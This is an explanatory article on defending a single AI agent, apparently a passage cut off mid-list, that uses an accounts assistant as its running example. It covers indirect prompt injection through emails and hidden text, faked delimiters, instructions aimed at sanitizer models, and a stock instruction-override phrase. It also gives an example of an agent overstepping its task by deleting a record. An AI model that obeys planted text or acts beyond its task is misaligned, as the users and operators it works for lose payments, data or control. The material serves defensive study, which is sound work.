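# Controls around a single AI agent: prompt sanitization, output filtering, data handling and monitoring

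## What is a single AI agent, and what are its controls meant to prevent?

An AI agent is a computer program in which a large language model chooses the next step and ordinary software carries it out. A chatbot answers a message and stops, whereas an agent with the job of paying the week's invoices opens the mailbox, reads the messages, looks up records, fills in payments and keeps going until it finishes or something stops it. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* divides an agent into a model, instructions and a set of tools, which are functions that let the agent use other programs, such as an email client or a database. The guide's definition excludes programs that use a language model without letting it control the workflow, such as simple chatbots and sentiment classifiers.

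Tools make agents useful but also let them do more harm. A bad chatbot answer can mislead its reader, while a bad tool call can move money, send a file to a stranger or delete a record before anyone has looked. Developers therefore put controls around agents, but they can't simply reuse the checks they built for chatbots. Chu (2026) points out in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* that a model without memory or tools takes one input and returns one output, so input and output filters cover it. An agent keeps state and plans over many steps, and harm can come from a combination of actions that were each within its authority.

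A recurring example will be a company's accounts assistant that reads supplier emails, looks up invoices and prepares payments. It receives a supplier's email containing an ordinary invoice and, further down, a sentence asking the assistant to change the supplier's bank account on file.

### The agent loop

The software around the model is called the harness. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the cycle that the harness runs in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The accounts assistant would work in the same way:

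1. The harness builds a prompt. It includes the operator's instructions (here, the company's rules for dealing with suppliers), descriptions of the available tools, and the user's request to prepare this week's payments.
2. The harness sends the prompt to the model, and the model generates a response.
3. If the response is a message to the user, the turn ends. If it is a tool call, meaning a structured request to run a named function with particular arguments, the loop continues. In this case the model requests the contents of the inbox.
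4. The harness runs the function and collects the result, which includes the email with the planted sentence.
5. The harness appends the result to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back to the model. The next response may be a request for an invoice record, the one after that a request to draft a payment, and so on until the model produces a final message.

The model emits text, and the harness turns some of that text into actions in the mailbox or at the bank. Because the model can't take these actions directly, a control can be placed between its request and the action.

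The prompt also grows. In Codex, each new prompt contains the whole of the previous one, and Bolin notes that a single turn could include hundreds of tool calls. When the text approaches the model's limit, the harness replaces the history with a shorter substitute. Until then, everything the agent has read stays in the prompt, so the supplier's email is still there when the model drafts the payment several steps later.

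These pieces of text do not deserve equal trust. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) classes the developer's and the user's prompts as trusted, retrieval databases and training data as partially trusted, and the results of tool calls as untrusted, since outsiders can influence what a tool returns. All of these except the training data end up in one running text.

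The accounts assistant is a single agent because one model does all the planning and makes all the tool calls. In the multi-agent designs that OpenAI describes, a manager agent calls specialist agents as tools, or agents hand tasks to one another as peers. *COSAiS Use Cases*, from the US standards institute NIST, also lists single-agent and multi-agent systems separately. Adding a second model that only scans emails or reviews payments would not make the assistant a multi-agent system in this sense, because that model plans nothing and calls no tools. OpenAI advises developers to get as much as they can from one agent before splitting the work, though it reports that some implementations struggle with fewer than ten overlapping tools, while others manage more than fifteen distinct ones.

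A single agent is easier to control in one respect, because every tool call starts from the same model and passes through the same harness. Still, a control may not cover every tool. For example, Codex confines its own shell tool to a sandbox, a restricted area of the computer, but Bolin notes that the sandbox does not cover tools from outside servers, which have to enforce their own limits.

### Direct and indirect prompt injection

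Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow instructions its operator did not authorize. The user types this text in a direct injection, while in an indirect injection someone plants it in content the agent will read, such as a web page, document or email. The sentence in the supplier's email is an attempted indirect injection. It can succeed because the model receives instructions and data as one stream of text and has no reliable way to tell them apart.

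*Not what you've signed up for* (2023), by Kai Greshake and colleagues, was an early study of indirect prompt injection and demonstrated it on real products, including Microsoft's Bing Chat. *CommandSans* (2025), by Das, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, lists later cases in web pages, email attachments and responses from online services. Research has also shifted toward indirect injection. Wang and colleagues collected 37 attack papers up to October 2025, of which 20 dealt with indirect injection and 17 with direct. The indirect papers made up most of the work specific to agents.

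A user who types a direct injection is usually working against the operator, perhaps to get a refund the rules forbid. In an indirect injection, the user is among the victims and may never see the injected text. This affects where a check has to go. The layered safety checks illustrated in OpenAI's guide examine the user's message, but at the accounts company that message is harmless and the attack comes in later, through a tool result.

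Some deceptive emails are not prompt injections. Suppose the supplier's email had told the company's staff that the supplier had moved to a new bank. That would be ordinary invoice fraud, which also works on human clerks. Das and colleagues make this distinction when labeling training data for their sanitizer, a program that strips instructions out of tool results. They mark a passage only if it addresses an AI system, so a payment request addressed to a human reader stays unmarked. A sanitizer built on that principle would let the fraudulent notice through, and the assistant could then change the account just as if it had obeyed a planted command.

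### Four failures

An attacker *hijacks* the agent when a planted instruction overrides the user's or the operator's. The assistant might stop preparing the payment the user asked for, or prepare it but also change the supplier's bank account. Most of the research concerns hijacking. In the survey by Wang and colleagues, 30 of the 37 attack papers study attacks on the integrity of the agent's behaviour or output, and only four study attacks on confidentiality.

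A *leak* occurs when data reaches someone who should not have it. Attackers often cause leaks by hijacking the agent first, and Wang and colleagues observe that the two kinds of attack increasingly converge. But a leak can also happen without an attacker. The assistant could answer one supplier's query by attaching another supplier's statement, and a filter that checks only for planted instructions would miss it.

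The assistant can also make plain *mistakes*. It might read 1,090 as 1,900, pay an invoice twice or match a credit note to the wrong account. In *AgentDojo*, Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found that the models of the day solved fewer than 66% of office and banking tasks with no attack under way. By October 2025, Das and colleagues had measured 89% on the same tasks for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, itself now an old model. Even that rate leaves about one task in nine undone or wrong, so an accounts department would still need to check the work.

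Finally, an agent can *exceed its task* even though no attacker or user told it to. Suppose the assistant finds two records for one supplier and deletes the one that looks like a duplicate. The payments it then prepares may be correct, but deleting the record was outside its task. Surveys of prompt injection do not cover this failure because they classify attacks, and this is not an attack. Sanitization cannot prevent it either, because the emails contain nothing to remove.

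An event can belong to more than one of these groups. Separating them is useful in practice because a company that buys an injection detector has done something about hijacking but possibly nothing about the rest.

### Containment, correctness and the place of each control

Containment limits what the agent can do, whatever text the model produces. Correctness controls test whether the result is right. Suppose the company's payment system lets the assistant draft payments only to accounts already on file, which it cannot edit. Even if the planted sentence completely controls the model's output, it cannot redirect the money. But the system would still accept a draft for 1,900 against an invoice for 1,090, because the supplier and the account are both genuine. Comparing each draft with its invoice would catch the wrong amount, but would not undo an email that had already sent bank details outside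 the company.

Debenedetti and colleagues describe an attack that containment cannot stop. A user asks for a hotel recommendation, and one hotel's listing contains text that makes the model always choose that hotel. The agent uses only the tools it should and takes no forbidden action, but its answer is corrupt. Only a check on the answer itself, for instance against prices or other reviews, could expose the attack.

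Wang and colleagues sort defences against injection by whether they intervene in the text, in the model or in the execution of tool calls. Controls against leaks, mistakes and overreach also act at other points in the agent's loop.

| Point in the loop | Control | In the accounts example |
|---|---|---|
| Between a tool result and the model | Prompt sanitization | Removes the sentence addressed to the assistant and keeps the invoice |
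| Inside the model | Training to resist planted instructions | The model treats the sentence as part of the email, not as an order |
| Between the model's output and its recipient | Output filter | Holds back a reply that contains another supplier's bank details |
| Wherever data enters, leaves or stays | Data-handling policy | Keeps payroll files out of the assistant's reach and sets a deletion date for old emails |
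| Alongside the loop, across many steps | Runtime monitor | Raises an alarm when a payment follows closely on a change of account |
| At the tools and the permissions behind them | Containment | Allows payment drafts but no release of funds and no edits to bank details |
| On the finished work | Correctness control | Compares each draft with the invoice and the purchase order |

### Three measures

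*Attack success rate* is the share of attempted injections in which the agent carries out the attacker's goal. *Utility* is the share of legitimate tasks the agent completes. A *false positive* is harmless text or a legitimate action that a control flags or blocks.

None of these metrics means much alone. For example, an agent that refuses every request has an attack success rate of zero. Das and colleagues found a similar effect when they added an injection detector to an agent running OpenAI's GPT-4o and stopped the agent whenever the detector raised an alarm. Attack success fell from 35% to zero, but utility with no attack present fell from 69% to 7% because false alarms kept stopping legitimate work.

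False positives matter a great deal because, as Das and colleagues stress, nearly all the traffic in a real system is harmless. Suppose the accounts assistant reads 1,000 emails a week, one of which contains a planted instruction, and a detector wrongly flags 2% of harmless emails. Staff would get about 20 false alarms a week (0.02 × 999) and at most one real one. A false positive rate that looks small in a research paper can therefore lead staff to switch the detector off.

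### AgentDojo

Many published figures on these controls come from AgentDojo, a test environment built by Debenedetti and colleagues at ETH Zurich and the company Invariant Labs. It simulates a bank, a travel agency, the messaging service Slack, and a workspace with email, calendar and cloud storage. Each setting has its own data, which the agent reads and changes using tools, of which there are 74 across the four settings. The first version had 27 attacker goals and 97 user tasks, some requiring up to 18 tool calls. One banking task is to pay the bill in a given file, which is close to the accounts assistant's routine work.

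AgentDojo pairs every user task with every attacker goal in the same setting, which gives 40 × 6 (workspace) + 21 × 5 (Slack) + 20 × 7 (travel) + 16 × 9 (banking) = 629 security cases. In each case, it inserts the attacker's text somewhere that an outsider could plausibly control and that the agent will read during the task, such as the body of an email. After the agent runs, ordinary code checks the stored data to see whether the user's task was done and whether the attacker's goal was met. The researchers chose code over a language model as the judge because an injection that fools the agent might also fool the judge.

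AgentDojo reports utility with and without an attack. Under attack, a case counts as solved only if the agent completes the user's task with no harmful side effects. The attack success rate needs more careful reading.

The success rate counts a goal only if the agent completes every part of it. One travel goal required the agent to book the most expensive hotel in Paris and email out the user's personal information. GPT-4o never did both, so the rate was 0%, but it often did one, and either would be a serious incident for a real customer.

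Weak models can also look safe. Debenedetti and colleagues found that more capable models tended to be easier to attack, and suggested that weaker ones often followed the injected instructions but failed to complete the attacker's task. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) explains that AgentDojo can run the attacker's goals as ordinary user requests to test whether a model is able to complete them, which helps distinguish resistance from inability.

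The success rate depends on the attack as well as the agent. Against GPT-4o, the same injection succeeded in 45.8% of cases in its neutral form and in 23.2% when it called the user by the wrong name. A low rate may only mean that the attack was weak. AgentDojo therefore lets researchers add new attacks, and it can count a case as compromised if any attack in a collection succeeds.

The 2024 scores are out of date, but the environment is still in use. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) ran 13 models from six providers through all four settings. The number of cases has also grown, to over 900 in recent descriptions. Much of the increase probably comes from a US government dataset, *agentdojo inspect*, which added attacker goals about mass data theft to the workspace. The original project then adopted these goals, each of which adds 40 cases.

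AgentDojo's first version left out a situation that matters in daily use, where a user gives the agent several tasks in a row without clearing its context. A planted instruction could then take effect during a later task that supplies the tools it needs. Wang and colleagues argue that most tasks in existing benchmarks are fully specified by the user's prompt, so a defence can score well by ignoring or suppressing what the agent reads while working. The accounts assistant could not ignore the supplier's email, because it contains the amount, due date and invoice number, a few lines above the sentence the assistant must not obey.

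## Why can text override an agent's instructions, and can the model learn to resist?

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, short chunks such as a word or part of a word. The accounts assistant's model receives the operator's rules, the user's request and the supplier's email in one sequence. The harness has a record of where each piece came from, but the model has only the tokens. It computes how likely each possible next token is, given everything before it.

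Harnesses separate the pieces with markers, such as one that opens the user's turn or a tool result. These markers are tokens too. Training teaches the model to treat the text after them differently, but nothing in the computation forces it to. Wang and colleagues contrast this with ordinary programs, which have isolated interfaces for different kinds of input. They describe a successful injection as a competition for attention, the mechanism that sets how much weight each earlier token has in predicting the next one. The planted sentence draws weight away from the operator's rules. Xu, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM agents security duality*, call the underlying failure "instruction boundary collapse". They say it also underlies jailbreaking, where a user gets a model to act against its safety training.

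Which instructions an agent should follow also depends on what the user has delegated in each task, and the prompt's format does not record that. A user might ask the assistant to set up a new supplier by following the steps in an onboarding document, and programmers routinely ask coding agents to follow a configuration file. In both cases, the agent should follow instructions that arrive through a tool. A model that ignored all such instructions would be safer against planted ones but couldn't do these jobs.

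### The comparison with SQL injection

Software engineers have faced a similar problem with SQL, the language programs use to query databases. Suppose a company's website has a box where suppliers type an invoice number, and the program pastes whatever they type into a query. A visitor can type text that ends the invoice number early and then adds a command. The database runs the command because nothing in the query marks which part the programmer wrote.

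Parameterized queries solve this. The program first sends the query with a placeholder for the invoice number, and the database works out the structure of the command from that. The visitor's text fills the placeholder only after the structure is fixed, so the database can only treat it as a value to look up, whatever it contains.

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), argues that language models do not separate instructions from data. A database handles the two differently, so engineers can enforce the distinction, but a language model only predicts the next token. He concludes that prompt injection may never be fully mitigated in the way SQL injection has been.

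A database can store an invoice number without interpreting it, but the accounts assistant has to interpret the supplier's email, so the email must pass through the same computation that decides what to do next. A harness can restore the separation between data and instructions by passing some values straight to a tool without showing them to the model, but this only works for text the model doesn't need to read.

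David C prefers to compare the model to a "confused deputy", an older security term for a program with broad permissions that someone with fewer permissions tricks into acting for them. Engineers can usually repair a confused deputy, but he regards language models as inherently confusable. He fears a repeat of SQL injection, which peaked around 2010, after many websites had come to rely on SQL but few had dealt with the risk. It took a decade of breaches before safer defaults made such attacks rare.

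### Marking the data

The simplest defences change only the prompt. A harness can wrap each tool result in delimiters, such as a pair of tags, and instruct the model to treat everything between them as data. It can also repeat the user's request after the tool result. Wang and colleagues note that models tend to follow recent or authoritative-sounding instructions over others, and the repetition makes the user's request the most recent one.

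Both methods help a little. When Debenedetti and colleagues tried them on GPT-4o in AgentDojo in 2024, delimiters cut attack success by roughly a quarter and repeating the request cut it by about half. But an attacker who can guess the closing delimiter can write a fake one and place the planted sentence after it. *Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents* (Copty, Haiby and colleagues, 2026) describes Polymorphic Prompt Assembling, which keeps changing the separators and the prompt's layout so that attackers can't predict them.

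Spotlighting, which Keegan Hines and colleagues at Microsoft introduced in 2024, marks the untrusted text throughout. In one version, the harness replaces the spaces in the supplier's email with an unusual character, and the operator instructs the model never to obey text that contains it. An attacker can't escape by faking a closing tag, because the marks run through the whole email. In another version, the harness encodes the whole email in different symbols, which the model has to decode as it reads. This separates the email from the instructions more sharply, but weaker models make decoding mistakes and could get the invoice amount wrong.

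Hines and colleagues reported that spotlighting cut the success rate of attacks on the GPT models of the time from over 50% to under 2%, but those attacks were not designed to defeat it. In October 2025, Milad Nasr and colleagues tuned their attacks to spotlighting and succeeded more than 90% of the time. David C still recommends marking data, but only to make injection harder. The mark shows where the email begins and ends, but the model's response to it is still probabilistic.

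### Training a model to rank its sources

Developers can tell a model in its prompt to distrust tool results, but they can also train it to do so by default. In 2024 Eric Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI proposed an instruction hierarchy, which ranks the operator's message above the user's and the user's above anything a tool returns. The model should follow a lower-ranked instruction unless it conflicts with a higher-ranked one. If the operator's rules forbid changes to bank details, the model should refuse a user's request to change them but still follow a request to reply in French.

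The researchers generated training examples of both kinds. For conflicting instructions, they trained the model to give the answer it would have given if it had never seen the lower-ranked text. They reported that the method improved GPT-3.5 Turbo's resistance to attempts to extract the operator's hidden instructions by 63%. The model also became more resistant to types of attack that were not in the training data, but it refused harmless requests somewhat more often.

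OpenAI still trains and tests for this ranking. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for OpenAI's current flagship model, reports a 99.99% success rate on tests in which a user tries to override the operator or developer. OpenAI calls this test saturated, meaning that scores are too close to the maximum to distinguish a good model from a better one. The test covers direct injection, not text planted in an email.

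### Training a model to ignore instructions in data

StruQ, short for structured queries, is the closest imitation of a parameterized query. Sizhe Chen and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, published it in 2024. It has two parts:

1. A front end, which is ordinary software, puts the instruction and the data into separate sections of the prompt with reserved markers. It deletes any copies of those markers from the data, so an attacker can't fake the start of a new instruction section.
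2. The researchers then fine-tune the model, meaning they train it further, on prompts in this format. Some of the prompts have an extra instruction planted in the data section, and the correct answer in the training set responds only to the real instruction.

The front end guarantees only that no text in the data can contain a reserved marker. The model has to learn to ignore instructions in the data, and it can fail to do so. Chen and colleagues found that hand-written attacks succeeded less than 2% of the time, but attacks optimized by computer against the model still often worked.

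SecAlign, from an overlapping group later in 2024, keeps the two sections but changes the training. StruQ shows the model only the right answer. SecAlign shows it a pair of answers to each prompt containing an injection: a good one that responds to the real request and a bad one that obeys the planted instruction. Write p for the probability that the model in training gives to an answer, and p₀ for the probability before training began. SecAlign tries to increase the margin

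m = log [p(good) / p₀(good)] − log [p(bad) / p₀(bad)].

The margin m grows when the good answer becomes more likely than it was, or the bad one less likely. Training minimizes the average of −log σ(βm) over all the examples, where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1 and β sets how strongly the margin counts. This penalty shrinks as the margin grows but never reaches zero, and neither does the probability of the bad answer. The penalty also covers only the injections in the training set, so the developers have to hope that the model learns to resist injections worded differently.

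It carried over fairly well at first, and the researchers reported attack success rates below 10%, even for attacks much more sophisticated than the ones in training. In 2025, however, Nishit Pandya and colleagues attacked both StruQ and SecAlign with full access to the models' internal parameters, and in some settings they succeeded at least 70% of the time. An outsider attacking a commercial model doesn't have that access, so the result overstates the danger to the accounts assistant, but it does show that the training hadn't built a boundary.

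Wang and colleagues suggest why early results in this field tend to look better than later ones. Fourteen of the 37 attack papers they collected used automated optimization to find effective text, while most defences and benchmarks still tested mainly against hand-written templates.

### Separate embeddings for instructions and data

ASIDE, which Egor Zverev and colleagues proposed in 2025, changes the model's architecture. A model converts every token into an embedding, a list of numbers on which all later computation operates. Normally the word "pay" has the same embedding in the operator's rules as in a supplier's email. Under ASIDE, the harness labels each token as instruction or data, and the model rotates the embeddings of the data tokens by 90 degrees, taking the numbers in pairs and turning each pair (a, b) into (−b, a). The rotation loses no information and adds no parameters, but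 later layers now receive different numbers for "pay" in an email than for "pay" in a rule.

ASIDE avoids the problem of faked delimiters because the harness sets the label, and an attacker can't produce a rotation by typing text. The label also applies to every token, including those deep inside a long document. Zverev and colleagues found that models trained this way separated instructions from data better than ordinary models, with no loss of usefulness. They also resisted injections better, even though their training included none.

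Unlike the data in a parameterized query, ASIDE's rotated embeddings pass through the same layers as the other embeddings and influence the same next token. The model still has to learn not to obey rotated text, and a sufficiently unusual email might get it to obey anyway. The experiments also used small open models, so they are weak evidence about a large commercial agent. A company that rents its model from a provider can't add ASIDE itself, because the change has to be made before and during training.

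Copty and colleagues point out that spotlighting, the instruction hierarchy, StruQ and SecAlign all lack a lasting description of what the agent is for. They protect the current request or the ranking of sources. If an employee with no hostile intent asks the accounts assistant to screen job applicants, the request doesn't violate that ranking, so these defences provide no basis for blocking it.

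### Resistance in current models

Developers now train their commercial models to resist injection. OpenAI used adversarial training for GPT-6 Astra, in which an automated attacker called GPT-Red generates malicious instructions and the model learns to resist them while still completing legitimate tasks. On OpenAI's internal tests of indirect injection, the share of attacks resisted rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, so the failure rate fell to about one eighteenth of its earlier level. These tests also rely on GPT-Red, so they may overstate how well the model resists other attacks.

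In a less reassuring outside test, the security company Gray Swan ran 1,810 attacks, selected from its public competitions, against agents that write code, operate a computer or call tools. With OpenAI's safeguards on, an attacker with 15 attempts at a scenario had an estimated 8.5% chance of succeeding at least once against Astra, compared with 27.0% against its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

Anthropic's models have done best on Gray Swan's test in the comparisons Anthropic has published. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) reports attack success rates for Claude Opus 5, released in July, of 0.2% on one attempt and 2.0% within 15. The best model from another company, Meta's Muse Spark, had a rate of 16.5% within 15. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, released in September, reports that the model did as well as Opus 5 or better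 on every injection test, which would put it at around 2% or lower within 15 attempts on Gray Swan's test. Anthropic adds that Opus 5.5 is more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions.

| Model | Test | Attack success by number of attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (2025) | Gray Swan, strong attacks | 1: 4.7%; 10: 33.6%; 100: 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Graphical interface, safeguards off | 1: 17.8%; 200: 78.6% |
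| Claude Opus 4.8 (May 2026) | Gray Swan, indirect injection | 1: 0.5%; 15: 5.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) | Gray Swan, indirect injection | 1: 0.2%; 15: 2.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | Gray Swan, indirect injection, safeguards on | 15: 8.5% |

The last two rows are not a ranking, because the two companies evidently used different selections of attacks or different settings. Anthropic's comparison put GPT-5.6 Sol at 20.0% within 15 attempts, and OpenAI's put the same model at 27.0%. OpenAI also warns that its figures for older models may come from later versions of them. Comparisons over time have a similar problem. VentureBeat found in 2026 that the major developers published results on different injection tests, and OpenAI has since retired two of its own because recent models had saturated them.

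An attacker's chance of success depends heavily on the number of attempts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reported the figures in the first row of the table. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, at least one of 100 attempts would succeed 1 − 0.953¹⁰⁰ = 99% of the time. The measured rate was 63%, so the chances were not independent. The agent probably resisted in some scenarios however often the attacker tried, and failed quickly in others. A company can't tell from an average rate which kind of scenario its own agent's situation resembles.

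Results also depend on where the agent works. VentureBeat reported from Anthropic's system card that Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment, even without extra safeguards. On a graphical interface, where the agent operates programs through the screen, attacks on the same model succeeded in 78.6% of cases by the 200th attempt. Extra safeguards reduced that only to 57.1%.

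Safeguards have helped more in web browsing. Anthropic tested Opus 4.5 in its browser extension against an adaptive attacker with 100 attempts per environment. Of the attacks the model encountered, 8.0% succeeded against the model alone and 1.4% with the improved safeguards. The 1.4% figure describes the product, including safeguards that a company calling the same model from its own harness may not get. By July 2026, no attack succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*.

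### A lower rate, without a guarantee

Zero successful attacks in 129 scenarios is a strong result, but the real failure rate could still be above zero. If one scenario in 44 (2.3%) were vulnerable, a random sample of 129 would include no vulnerable scenarios about 5% of the time. That calculation holds only if future attacks resemble the tested ones, and attackers have good reason to look for ones that don't.

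Small failure rates matter because attackers can easily make many attempts. If an attacker sent 15 different emails to each of 1,000 companies whose assistants fail at Opus 5's rate of 2.0% within 15 attempts, about 20 companies would be compromised. Anthropic described a 1% attack success rate against its browser extension as "meaningful risk" and added that no browser agent is immune.

Training has still achieved a great deal. Between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, released about two months apart, attackers' success rate within 15 attempts fell by almost two thirds, and an attacker who needs many tries leaves more traces for someone to notice. But training can't give any model the assurance of a parameterized query, which blocks injection from every possible input because of how the database is built. Developers can only estimate how training will affect a model's response to an untested email. David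 C therefore advises them to be wary of any product that claims to stop prompt injection, and to rely mainly on limits that ordinary software enforces. He suggests that a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk may not be a good use for a language model.

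## How does prompt sanitization work?

Prompt sanitization means removing, rewriting or neutralizing instruction-like text before the agent's model reads it. Training is meant to make the model ignore the planted sentence in the supplier's email, while a sanitizer is meant to keep the sentence out of the prompt, or to let it through only in a form the model is unlikely to obey. The sanitizer runs in the harness, so a company can add one without the model provider's help.

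A filter on the user's message would miss the planted sentence, which arrives later in a tool result. The sanitizer therefore has to process every tool result. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues, 2025) treats them all as potentially hostile because it assumes the defender doesn't know in advance which tools an attacker has reached. Even the company's own database could return a note that a supplier typed into a form. Uploaded files need the same treatment. *Render Before Reading* (Zhang, Baroian and colleagues, 2026) classes them as untrusted even when the user wrote them, because the harness usually can't verify where the text came from.

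### Plain text and hidden content

The crudest method is to convert each document to plain text. An email in HTML, the format of web pages, contains a lot that its reader never sees, such as comments, image descriptions and text that the styling hides. Hidden text is useful to attackers because the model reads it without a person noticing. *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a job application with an instruction in white letters on a white background.

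The converter has to find hidden text before it discards the formatting. A converter that only strips out the HTML tags also removes the color information, so an instruction hidden in white text reaches the model as ordinary text, with no sign that someone hid it. A more careful converter works out what would appear on the screen, keeps only that, and deletes invisible characters.

Converting the supplier's email to plain text takes almost no effort and removes the sentence if it was hidden, but not if it is visible below the invoice. Conversion can also damage the invoice, because a table flattened into a line of text may no longer show which figure is the price and which is the quantity.

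### Pattern matching

A pattern matcher searches the text for wordings known from earlier attacks and deletes them or raises an alarm. It is fast and gives the same result every time. But as Yu, Cheng and Liu (2026) point out in *Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing*, it recognizes only known patterns. The sentence in the supplier's email could be a polite request that contains no listed phrase. A broader pattern, such as any sentence containing both "change" and "account", would catch it along with many genuine queries.

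Trained classifiers can have the same weakness. Wang and colleagues tested PromptGuard, a small detector from Meta, on InjecAgent, a benchmark of about 1,000 simulated tool results containing attacks. When the attacks included a stock phrase telling the model to ignore its earlier instructions, PromptGuard reduced their success rate against OpenAI's GPT-4o from 38.6% to 0.1%. Without the phrase, the rate fell only from 34.4% to 33.8%, apparently because the detector had learned to recognize little besides that phrase.

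### Blocking a whole document

A blocking classifier scores an entire tool result. If the score passes a threshold, the harness withholds the result or stops the agent. Some classifiers learn from examples of attacks. DataSentinel tests the result indirectly, by giving it to a model trained to be easy to hijack, along with an instruction to repeat a code. If the model doesn't repeat the code, something in the result probably diverted it.

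*PromptArmor* (Shi, Zhu et al., 2025) measured two such detectors on AgentDojo's tool results. One based on DeBERTa, a small text-classification model, wrongly flagged 28.41% of the clean results and missed 22.03% of the contaminated ones. DataSentinel wrongly flagged only 0.10% but missed 48.78%.

False alarms accumulate over a task. If the accounts assistant reads five harmless tool results and each has an independent 28.41% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.7159⁵ = 81%. This helps explain how a moderately accurate detector can make an agent nearly useless.

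Results for the same detector also vary between research groups. Wang and colleagues found that DataSentinel cut GPT-4o's utility from 81.4% to 36.6% when there was no attack. They attributed the drop to false positives, which is hard to reconcile with the 0.10% false positive rate the other group reported. Wang and colleagues used the larger of two published versions, and the other group may have used the smaller.

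Withholding a flagged email can cause problems even when the alarm is correct. The supplier's email contains a genuine invoice, so if the harness withholds the whole email, the supplier doesn't get paid. An attacker who wanted only to disrupt payments could exploit this by adding suspicious text to ordinary correspondence.

### Removing passages with a language model

PromptArmor removes only the suspect passage from a tool result. The harness sends each result to a second, general-purpose language model, which checks it for an injection. If the model finds one, it copies out the injected passage, and ordinary software deletes that passage from the result. The copy may differ slightly in spacing or punctuation, so the software looks for the same words in the same order and allows any characters between them.

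Shi and colleagues ran four standard attacks against an agent using GPT-4.1 and counted a case as compromised if any of the four succeeded. Attack success fell from 54.53% to zero when GPT-4.1 also served as the filter. The filter flagged 0.56% of clean tool results. At that rate, it would raise five or six false alarms among 1,000 supplier emails, each time removing a passage rather than the whole email. The older GPT-3.5 Turbo did worse as the filter, flagging 11.24% of clean results and letting 6.84% of attacks succeed.

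The loose matching could delete legitimate text in the accounts example. Suppose the planted sentence begins with "please", and so does an earlier line asking for payment of 1,090. A search that allows any number of characters between words could start at the first "please" and delete everything through the end of the planted sentence, including the amount. Limiting the number of characters allowed between words would reduce this risk.

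DataFilter, from the Berkeley group behind StruQ and SecAlign, uses a model trained for the job. It is a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. The harness gives it the user's task u and the untrusted text x, and the filter writes out a cleaned copy. Training minimizes

L = −log p(x_clean | u, x),

where x_clean is the text without the injection and p is the probability that the filter gives to that exact output. The loss is small when the filter copies the harmless text faithfully and leaves out the injection.

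Wang and colleagues built the training set from about 19,000 ordinary examples, each pairing an instruction with some data. They included every example once without an attack, so that the filter would learn to leave clean text alone, and three more times with another example's instruction and data planted in it. They put the planted text at the start in 20% of cases, at the end in 20%, and at a random point between the two in the other 60%.

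Language models can make mistakes when copying text. After deleting an injection, early versions of the filter sometimes invented a continuation of the document or repeated themselves without stopping. To address these faults, the researchers added a special token to mark the end of the output and examples in which the clean text broke off abruptly. But a filter that rewrites the supplier's email could still miscopy a digit of the invoice number. PromptArmor avoids this risk because it leaves the text it doesn't delete unchanged.

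Many tools return structured data, in which each field has a name and a value. DataFilter cleans the names and values separately and then rebuilds the structure, because filtering everything as one string could make the data unreadable to other software.

In tests on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, DataFilter cut the success rate of the strongest of four fixed attacks from 42.5% to zero, and none of the four succeeded more than 1.2% of the time. Without an attack, utility fell from 81.4% to 79.4%. Wang and colleagues estimated that the filter would add 3.7% to the cost of an agent running GPT-5.1 and 4.0% to its running time.

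Zhang and colleagues later tested DataFilter with newer models and three attacks that an automated attacker had found. DataFilter cut attack success from 82.1% to 32.1% on GPT-5.4 mini and from 87.5% to 12.5% on GPT-5.4. These are large reductions, but not to the near-zero rates of the earlier tests. The group was promoting a competing defence, though it didn't tune the attacks to each defence separately.

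Bhagwatkar and colleagues built their Sanitizer from a general-purpose model with no special training. It receives the user's task and the tool result, rewrites the result without suspected injections, and explains what it removed. On GPT-4o, attack success fell from 57.69% to zero. Utility with no attack fell from 83.02% to 74.09%, although the margins of error overlap. They examined nine tasks that repeatedly failed with the Sanitizer in place and attributed seven to the agent's mistakes and two to the removal of content the agent needed. They also report no false positives, so that count evidently missed some harmful deletions.

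A second filter, the Minimizer, works on the tool call instead of the result. Before the harness runs a call, the Minimizer compares its arguments with the user's task and removes private information the task doesn't require. If the accounts assistant were about to send one supplier another supplier's bank details, the Minimizer should remove them. It wouldn't necessarily stop an attacker from changing a supplier's bank account, because the new account number is the attacker's own and reveals nothing private. On its own, the Minimizer cut the attack success rate only to 18.15%. With both filters, no attacks succeeded, but utility with no attack fell to 58.41% because the Minimizer also removed information that some tasks needed.

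Two flaws in AgentDojo make these utility figures harder to interpret. Bhagwatkar and colleagues found that some attacks overwrote data the agent needed, such as the items and amounts on a bill. No sanitizer could recover that data, so the agent failed the task even if it resisted the attack. The benchmark also marked some completed tasks as failures because the agent had sent an extra message. Correcting these flaws raised the utility of GPT-4o without defenses from 60.87% to 72.19% under one attack.

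### Checking that the rewriting worked

PromptArmor, DataFilter and the Sanitizer all use language models that can follow instructions, and these models read the attacker's text. An email could therefore contain a second instruction telling the filter to leave the planted sentence alone.

Soft Instruction Control, which Walter, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) describe in *Soft Instruction De-escalation Defense*, includes a test for this. It handles a tool result as follows:

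1. The harness adds a harmless instruction of its own to the text, such as an order to clean the windows.
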